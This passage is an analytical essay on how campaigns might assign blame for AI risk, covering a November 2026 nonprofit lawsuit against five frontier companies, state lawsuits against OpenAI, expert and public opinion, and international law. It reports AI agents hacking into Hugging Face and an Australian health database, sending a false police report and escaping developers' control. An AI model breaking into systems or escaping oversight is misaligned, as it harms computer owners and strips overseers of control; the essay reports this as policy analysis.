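OpenAI came close to being a culprit in the full sense over the July attack on Hugging Face, but the damage was limited. A campaign for an international limit needs someone to blame for a much larger danger, and the frontier companies as a group are the obvious candidates. They are few, rich and famous, and their own executives have described the danger in public. In November 2026, before any catastrophe, four American nonprofits asked a court to stop five of them.

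### How short the list is

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and projected that the biggest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

AI computing power is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined 500 large clusters of AI chips. Companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in the data, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are rough because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. The research group Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more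 than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A campaigner can therefore name nearly every serious candidate for blame in one sentence, whereas Heede's list of carbon majors had 90 producers. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger firms, and campaigners have to decide whether to blame those firms too. The NESS test does not settle the question, because both those firms and the power station that supplies the electricity pass it.

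The list is also more useful for a scenario where one company loses control of its own system than for gradual disempowerment, where employers and governments make most of the decisions.

### The complaint of 12 November

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

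The plaintiffs quote several executives at length but sue none of them. They also leave out chipmakers, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, foreign developers and governments. Some of these omissions are practical, since a California judge has little power over a Chinese laboratory that does no business in the state.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

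1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

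The fourth is the easiest to prove, because breaking into a computer is already a crime when a person does it, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The first two would matter most to a campaign against superintelligence, but the legal case is weakest there because they describe research, and the plaintiffs will have to explain which existing law it breaks.

The plaintiffs are seeking much more than a ban on hacking. They want the court to forbid any system more capable than the defendants' best on the day of filing, and to forbid AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research towards more capable ones (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). Freezing all five companies at once would answer part of the replacement argument, because none of them could overtake another, but a sixth company could still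 catch up.

Four of the five companies are also defendants in an antitrust case, described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs in that case accuse them of agreeing to slow down, while other plaintiffs accuse them of refusing to.

### What the executives' warnings prove

Much of the complaint's opening is in the defendants' own words. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In November, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance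 industry could cover.

The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the companies know what they are risking. Tobacco's critics needed leaked memos to prove the same thing, because the manufacturers denied the danger in public. But the AI companies' openness also weakens the accusation in one respect, because it is hard to argue that a company hid a danger its chief executive kept mentioning in interviews.

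The statements also vary in strength as evidence. Altman made both of his 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said only that superhuman AI raised "many important concerns", including keeping humanity in control of it. Estimating a general probability of disaster is also different from knowing that a particular model will fail in a particular way, and a defendant's lawyer would say that the warnings show a company taking the problem seriously.

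Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs' case has a related weakness, because it assumes that people can't control a system they don't fully understand. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft or a new drug will do, yet regulators allow both because the risks can be tested, limited and monitored. But regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, and nobody has to approve a frontier model before people use it, so the comparison helps the companies less than it seems to. A court should still ask his underlying question, which is whether the available controls are adequate for the size of the risk.

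California's Unfair Competition Law does not formally require proof that a company knew it was doing wrong. Knowledge matters more to the plaintiffs' claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was poisonous. Those plaintiffs did not have to show which company's paint was on which wall. The ruling is an encouraging precedent for anyone trying to blame several AI companies for one danger, but in that case the paint had already poisoned children, so the harm was not just a future risk.

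### What the nonprofits still have to show

The plaintiffs do allege present harm. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Their examples include an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Besides the July attack, their opening paragraph describes four incidents, two involving OpenAI's models and two involving Anthropic's. The case against the other three companies therefore has to rest on other incidents or on the danger of what they are building.

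Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have also had to show that they themselves lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI, and this is probably their best argument. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed an association of doctors to sue an insurer on a similar basis. But a nonprofit that exists partly to oppose dangerous AI may find it hard to prove that opposing it was a diversion.

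The hardest step is persuading a judge to order a freeze. Californian judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, which they regard as work for legislators. A limit on the capability of all future AI models looks very much like such policy. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one, which is hard because models improve at some tasks while getting worse at others. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have strong evidence of danger but a much weaker case for this order. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* reports skepticism among lawyers.

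Earlier lawsuits give little encouragement. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI could demonstrate safety measures it had itself called for. A class action summarised by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, sought a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's models and on their commercial development. Neither suit stopped the company. But these plaintiffs could not cite the July attack, and they sued before AI agents were breaking into computers on their own.

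As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately reply. OpenAI's reply to a separate lawsuit by Florida suggests one line of defence. A spokesman said the company wanted policies that applied to the entire industry, "not just one company". That objection is reasonable in a case against OpenAI alone, but much less persuasive when most of its main American rivals are co-defendants.

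### The states have victims to point to

US state attorneys general have brought cases that look more like the old campaigns. Florida sued first, in June. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, addicted children and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. It names Altman as a defendant and says he personally chose which features went into the product. It attributes the harm to a "quest to win the AI arms race", which treats the race as a motive rather than an excuse.

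The July attack gave the states a second grievance. In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model without reasonable controls (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told the company to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing and to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The attorneys general treated the company as the main actor, whereas many journalists had given that role to the model.

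On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general joined the equivalent action against Meta in 2023.

| | Four nonprofits | Eight states | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five companies | OpenAI | OpenAI and Sam Altman |
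| Main legal ground | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | Consumer protection | Deceptive trade practices and public nuisance |
| People harmed | The public, owners of hacked computers and the nonprofits themselves | ChatGPT users, including teenagers, and people whom users attacked | Users, children and victims of shootings |
| Limit sought on AI development | No system more capable than those of 12 November 2026 | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | No new models without outside oversight |

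Identified victims make the states' case easier to understand, though the causal chain is not especially short, because a death usually also involves a user's decision to act. The states address this partly by accusing OpenAI of deception for telling parents that the product was safe. They also argue that the harm was foreseeable and that OpenAI undermined safety for profit, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is still improving them.

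The states have linked these ordinary harms to a much larger fear. Idaho told the court that OpenAI's recklessness had produced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Keck and Sikkink described activists taking the same approach to other structural problems. But a settlement could resolve the claims over ordinary harms without addressing the larger fear. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended claims by nearly every state and left its basic business in place. OpenAI could offer similar terms for teenagers and keep training larger models.

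It is too early to say whether the lawsuits have changed what OpenAI does. In September, after Florida asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But its agents' second escape, reported the same month, was reason enough to pause even without a lawsuit.

### Whom experts hold responsible

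*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of expert opinion on this question. It surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

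Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the 24 risks. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3, although the experts thought this group and AI users had the most to lose. On most risks, at least 90 per cent of the ratings for developers fell within one point of the median, which was the study's test for consensus. The experts gave comparatively low ratings to companies that supply computing power, which is some support for leaving Microsoft and Amazon out of a lawsuit.

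These experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other thresholds, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. The experts ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

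The study is useful to campaigners but easy to misread. The experts judged who should deal with a risk, which is forward-looking responsibility. Their ratings combined an actor's duty to act, ability to act and causal influence on the harm, so a high score does not mean that a company has done anything wrong. They also rated developers as a type and did not compare individual companies such as OpenAI and Google. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. They conclude that voluntary action will not be enough, and their results point to governments as much as to companies.

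### Whom the public would blame

Polls seldom ask whom people would blame for an AI catastrophe, so the closest evidence is about trust and liability. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 73 per cent of American voters thought AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create, and 11 per cent thought they should not. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

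A campaign against the companies therefore starts with a sympathetic audience, at least in the United States. But people who distrust a company don't necessarily think it is guilty, and the same people distrust the institution that would have to restrain it. Opinion could also change after a disaster. The experiments on blaming machines suggest that people would direct some of their anger at the AI system itself, especially if the first reports said it had gone rogue.

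### Does shaming companies work?

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) offers some of the best evidence that publicity changes what companies do. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency issued a press release whenever it fined an employer more than a certain amount. Johnson compared what happened after fines just above and just below that cut-off. A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

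The companies that improved in Johnson's study were neighbours of the one in the news. An accusation against OpenAI could similarly make Google more careful, even if OpenAI ignored it. But the employers in the study knew exactly what would put them in the next press release because inspectors applied written rules, and AI companies have few such rules.

Pressure on famous brands has also raised wages. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok (*Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, 2010). Real wages rose much more in the factories that activists targeted than in comparable ones. Profits and investment fell, and small factories were more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall. The brands could afford the change because wages were a small part of the price of a shoe.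 Giving up the next generation of AI models would cost a frontier company far more.

Brayden King and Sarah Soule found that protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 also typically lowered the target's share price by between 0.4 and 1 per cent. King later found that companies gave in to a minority of boycotts, mostly when the press covered them widely and the company's reputation was already declining. A 1 per cent fall is unlikely to deter a company whose investors expect it to transform the economy.

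Companies can also respond by improving their image. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts from 1990 to 2005. After a boycott began, the targeted companies published more announcements of their good works, and those with strong reputations did this most.

These studies suggest that shaming works best when the demand is specific, affordable and easy to check, such as a demand that a company publish its safety tests. A demand that a company stop building its main product doesn't meet those conditions, and none of these studies shows a company agreeing to that because activists had embarrassed it.

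AI companies can lose customers over their conduct. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the military's terms. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in a day. Altman conceded within days that the company had rushed the deal, and he added limits on domestic surveillance. But many who left switched to Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A boycott of one frontier company can punish it for a particular decision while enriching another, so it is a poor way to slow the whole industry.

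### Protests, scorecards and broken promises

Most groups that campaign against AI companies have chosen smaller demands. In June 2025 about 60 supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to frontier development, staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the safety report it had promised at a summit in Seoul. Google, which had published a short document some weeks after the release, said it was honouring its commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter repeating the accusation.

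The charge was narrow, but it met the conditions for a culprit better than any general accusation of endangering humanity. Google had made the promise, the release happened on a specific date, and the company could easily have published the report on time. Nobody had to establish how likely a catastrophe was. A broken promise is also useful evidence across borders, because people who disagree about AI can agree that a company should do what it said it would.

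Other groups monitor individual companies. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, built a tracker showing which companies had published the safety policies they promised in Seoul. It also records changes that companies quietly make to their policies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In its July 2025 index, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and none of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems smarter than people.

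Research on ratings gives some reason to think this can work. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than other companies, particularly where improvement was cheap. A scorecard is also fairer than blaming a whole industry, because it rewards the companies that do better. Its drawback for a campaign against superintelligence is that the top-rated company can advertise its rating while continuing to work toward superintelligence.

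Companies can avoid future accusations by promising less. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors had not made an equivalent one. Trackers can record when a company drops a promise, but there is then less for them to check in the future.

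Companies targeted by campaigners sometimes fight back. In 2025, as part of its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to the Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding them, and the critics called this intimidation. Even an unsuccessful demand for documents can be expensive for a small charity.

### Punishing the companies that speak up

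A campaign built on executives' warnings may hurt the most candid company. The nonprofits found plenty to quote from Amodei and Altman and much less from Zuckerberg. The same applies to incidents. Bot Mutiny lists reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the European Union's AI Office had both sought information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose failures had already become public. A lawyer advising a rival would therefore tell its staff to write less down.

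Campaigners can answer that the most important warnings are already public and that companies can't easily stop giving them. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks, which is why Anthropic discussed uninsurable harm in a filing. Campaigners also don't have to blame a company for warning. They accuse it of carrying on without adequate precautions, which would have been no better if it had stayed silent.

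These replies work for past statements and for risks that the law already requires companies to disclose, but they are less convincing for an engineer deciding whether to report a near miss. Aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though deliberate violations and crimes are not protected. AI campaigners could support a similar system and save their strongest criticism for incidents that a company concealed.

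### Developers beyond the campaign's reach

A freeze on five American companies would not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot in China, or Mistral in France. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models, and nobody can recall the copies. Shaming is also weakest against companies with few customers in the countries where the campaigners live.

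This objection is stronger than the replacement argument that each American company makes about the others, because here the possible replacements are outside the proposed limit. But they would not replace the American companies immediately, because those companies have most of the computing power and their followers would no longer have a leader to imitate. The length of the delay is uncertain, but it would probably be shortest where the leading methods are already public.

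The infant formula campaign overcame a similar problem by using its boycott of Nestlé to help win a code that covered every manufacturer. A campaign against the American AI companies could aim for the same result if it asked them to support a rule for every developer. If it stopped after winning a freeze on five firms, their rivals could continue without restriction.

### When the accused agree with their accusers

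A campaign will find it hard to cast a company as a villain when the company repeats the campaign's own warnings. Nestlé and the tobacco manufacturers disputed the charges against them, so onlookers could tell the two sides apart. Now that Amodei and many employees of frontier companies have publicly worried about the pace of AI, the companies can look to onlookers like part of the movement.

Frontier companies may sometimes be useful members of a campaign to limit AI. After its settlement in August, Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar protections for children, and Fortune describes OpenAI as making a similar appeal. A company that has accepted a costly restriction has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept it too, and campaigners could exploit that. The danger is that a company gets credit for the appeal before it has accepted any restriction.

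Campaigners can tell real support from nominal support by asking a company for something it could refuse, such as backing a particular bill that would delay its own next model. A company can support "safety" or "pacing" without committing to anything.

### When blame becomes personal

Accusations against a company usually come to focus on one person. Florida's complaint quotes a board member who said Altman had an almost sociopathic lack of concern for the consequences of deceiving people. A state has good reasons to name a chief executive in a lawsuit, since it may need to prove who made a decision, and a judge will examine the evidence. Campaign supporters who hear that the same man may kill their children have no similar procedure for testing the accusation.

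The risk of violence is real. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had abandoned its principle of non-violence and that it had warned the police. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors said he was carrying an anti-AI document that named company leaders. PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack.

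One or two attacks don't prove that criticism of AI companies causes violence, and companies would gain a great deal if critics had to stay quiet for fear of provoking someone. But while most activists accuse a company of harming some people, these campaigners accuse a few named individuals of risking everybody's life, and an unstable listener may think that almost anything would be justified to stop them.

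Campaign groups can lower that risk without giving up the accusation. They can expel members who threaten violence and report them to the police, as Stop AI says it did. They can also direct their demands at decisions that a board, a court or a legislature could change. An attack on a chief executive would not even achieve the attacker's aim, because the successor would have the same investors, rivals and half-trained model.

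## Blaming states

A government can stop all the developers in its territory at once, so none of them would lose ground to a domestic rival. American officials used a small part of this power in 2026, when they delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A campaign could accuse a state of pushing its companies to race or of failing to restrain them. The second charge is usually easier to prove, since officials rarely order a company to be reckless.

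The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can deserve blame if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Some people doubt that a state can deserve blame, because only its officials make choices, but most governments meet List and Pettit's conditions when they decide whether to regulate an industry. International lawyers treat the state as a legal person that outlives its governments, so a new president inherits the last one's obligations.

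### When a state is responsible in law

The standard rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible if an act or a failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not require the state to have intended any harm, although a particular obligation may.

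Attribution means treating somebody's conduct as the state's own. Whatever an army or a ministry does counts as an act of the state, even if the officials exceeded their orders. A private company's conduct normally doesn't count, even if the company receives subsidies or the state owns some of its shares. It does count if officials directed or controlled the conduct, or if the government later adopted it as its own. An attack on a foreign power station by an army's AI system is therefore an attack by the state, while the same attack by a private company's system during a test normally isn't.

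The state can still be responsible for letting it happen. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable care that activities in its territory do not seriously harm other states. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged farms in the American state of Washington, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court thought it enough that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

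Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as when two governments run a dangerous project together. An injured state can pursue either of them, but it can't collect more than its total loss. The Commission's commentary distinguishes this from a case in which several states separately pollute one river, where each state answers for its own wrongful act. An AI race looks more like the river case, because each government separately decides how far to control its own companies.

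The articles also limit the excuse that a rival left the state no choice. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if breaking its obligation was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It can't use the plea if it contributed to the emergency. A government that had spent years urging its companies to beat a rival would find it hard to deny that it had contributed.

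### The climate opinion of July 2025

Climate change gave the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, a much harder problem than pollution from a smelter. Every country emits greenhouse gases, and no country's emissions cause a particular flood by themselves. Law students from Pacific islands started a campaign for a ruling, and the government of Vanuatu took it up. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what states must do and what the legal consequences are if they don't. The court's answer is advisory, so it binds nobody, and the judges did not assess any individual country.

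Some governments argued that emitting gases is lawful and that private companies do most of it. The court replied that the wrongful act is the state's failure to take proper care, for example by not limiting what companies emit, rather than the emission itself. Because that failure is the state's own, the companies' conduct doesn't have to be attributable to the state. The court said that granting fossil fuel subsidies or exploration licences may breach the duty.

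Due diligence requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it, including assessing risks, consulting other states and enforcing its own rules, but does not require it to succeed. States with greater capabilities must do more. The court called the standard "stringent" for climate change because the danger is serious and well established. It added a duty to co-operate because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little.

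The court then separated responsibility from reparation. A state can be responsible for a breach whether or not anyone can prove that the breach caused damage. Causation matters only when an injured state wants reparation. That state must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. Some governments had argued that this link was impossible to prove for a harm with so many contributors, and others that the court should presume it. The court rejected both positions, holding that a state is not excused because a harm has many causes, but that the injured state must prove the link in each case.

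An injured state may pursue any one of the responsible states without pursuing the others. Because every state has an interest in the climate, even an uninjured state can demand that another stop its breach, though it can't claim compensation for itself. This right is the most useful part of the opinion for people who want to prevent a disaster, because it doesn't depend on damage having already happened.

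### What would carry over to AI

| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | States must take care to prevent significant environmental harm. | The older duty not to let one's territory be used to harm others may apply, but no international court seems to have applied it to AI. |
| Private companies | Failing to regulate them can be the state's own wrongful act. | The same reasoning fits well. |
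| Many contributors | Each state answers for its own breach. | The same reasoning fits well. |
| Evidence of danger | The court called the risk "indisputably established". | Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. |
| Measuring shares | Scientists can estimate each country's emissions in tonnes. | No agreed unit exists. Computing power is a rough guide. |
| Detailed standards | Climate treaties supply many of them. | No treaty limits the training of frontier models. |
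| Who may complain | Any state, because the climate is a common interest. | Human survival is plausibly a common interest too, but nobody has tested the argument. |

The court's treatment of diffuse causation therefore applies better to AI than its treatment of the danger does. If an AI agent from an American company destroyed hospital records in Kenya, Kenya could argue that the United States should have required better safeguards, without having to show that any American official wanted the attack. The argument would be much weaker before an incident, because the United States could reply that it had weighed a disputed risk and reached a reasonable view.

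Kenya would also struggle to find a court that could hear its case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction either. An advisory opinion needs neither country's consent, and a majority of the General Assembly could request one on AI. The opinion could give campaigners an authoritative statement of what care a state owes to others, but it would not be binding.

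### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government's main defence is the replacement argument, with China in place of a rival company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in early September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

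President Trump took the same position after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that unnamed "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not describe any. The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Congress was divided and had done little. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

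Chinese officials also dismissed the American alarm as fearmongering. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that their more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. But their public statements changed during the autumn. In September the authorities published a new safety framework that lists loss of control among the risks. Later that month Xi Jinping told Trump that the two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

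In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about the risk (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

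In September, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and to a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the White House's account of the dialogue, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) also describes the channel. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and gave few details.

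Neither government appears to have offered to stop if the other did, so Bessent's claim about what China would do is still a prediction. Each government can also now less easily say that it lacked the knowledge needed for blame. Xi's remarks and the *Qiushi* essay would make it hard for Beijing to say later that nobody had considered losing control of AI. Trump dismissed the warnings, so Washington could not say it never heard them.

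### Would China carry on at the same speed?

Bessent may be right that China would not pause. His argument also assumes that China would overtake the United States during an American pause, which depends on how long the pause lasts.

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. Two sites are not enough to compare the countries' totals, and Chinese companies also use other data centres, some of them abroad. But the estimate is consistent with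 the broader survey described earlier, which found most of the computing power in the United States.

The gap in capability is smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. If the Americans stopped and the Chinese kept up their old pace, the Chinese would catch up in about seven months, or 14 at half that pace. They would probably slow down somewhat without a leader to copy. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

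On these figures, the United States could stop for a few months without falling behind, but it could not safely assume the same about a stop lasting several years. The figures could be too high or too low. Laboratories in both countries keep some models secret, China may get better chips, and AI that speeds up research could make a short lead either more valuable or easier to lose. Even so, "China won't stop" is a much better argument against an indefinite halt by one country than against a short pause.

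Another version of the argument concerns influence more than capability. Leavy (2026) worries in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that developing countries will build on Chinese models that anyone can download. People had downloaded one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen, three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's proposed controls would stop American companies from competing with it. This is a fair objection to rules that make open release impossible, but a limit on training more powerful models would not prevent anyone from giving away existing ones.

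Chinese officials can use the same argument against the United States, with better evidence, because the American government has said publicly that it won't pause. Bessent's statement gives Beijing a reason to carry on, and if it does, that would seem to prove him right.

### Does shaming a state work?

Most of the evidence on shaming states comes from research on human rights. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when Amnesty International, the UN's human rights commission or the Western press had publicised their abuses. Shamed governments often improved political rights afterwards, for instance by holding elections, but killings, torture and disappearances rarely stopped and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments could not control the people committing the violence, while others made easy reforms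 and used more terror to limit their effects.

Critics tend to shame a government when its conduct is already getting worse, so the shaming may not be the cause of later abuses. Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012), a study of mass killings between 1976 and 2008, found that publicity was followed by less severe killing. Publicity can evidently matter even in extreme cases, but a campaign should expect governments to make the easiest concessions. For AI, they might sign a declaration or open a safety institute while the training of advanced models continues.

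The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten examined a UN procedure in which all member states periodically review one another's human rights records (*The Relational Politics of Shame*, 2018). States were more lenient towards their allies and strategic partners. They were also more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than one with the same content from a more distant state. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that criticism from a rival often backfires, because citizens see it as an attack on their country and leaders gain by defying it. Rivals keep criticising because they risk little and it pleases audiences at home.

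States can accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and nobody has run such a study on AI. But governments regard AI as a source of national strength, which probably makes them more suspicious of a rival's motives than they would be in a debate about prisons. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, already shows such suspicion. It discusses Anthropic's warnings alongside the company's planned share sale and work for the American military, and reports the view that a pause would protect Anthropic's lead. A demand from the American government would probably meet more suspicion than this proposal from a private company. Terman's argument implies that Britain or Japan would have a better chance than China of influencing the United States.

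### Powerful states outside the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest attempt to stigmatise powerful states that refuse to join. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the treaty, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its supporters had learned from the landmine campaign and did not wait for the nuclear-armed states, all nine of which stayed away from the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

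The treaty came into force in 2021, and by late 2025 it had 74 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. As far as anyone can tell, no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 in early 2025.

There are some signs of stigma. In 2018 the large Dutch pension fund ABP decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, under a policy that considered whether a treaty aimed to abolish the product. In 2020 the American government wrote to states that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons and urged them to withdraw, which it probably would not have done if it thought the treaty was harmless. Supporters say that stigma takes decades to work, which may be true, but a campaign against superintelligence may have only a few years.

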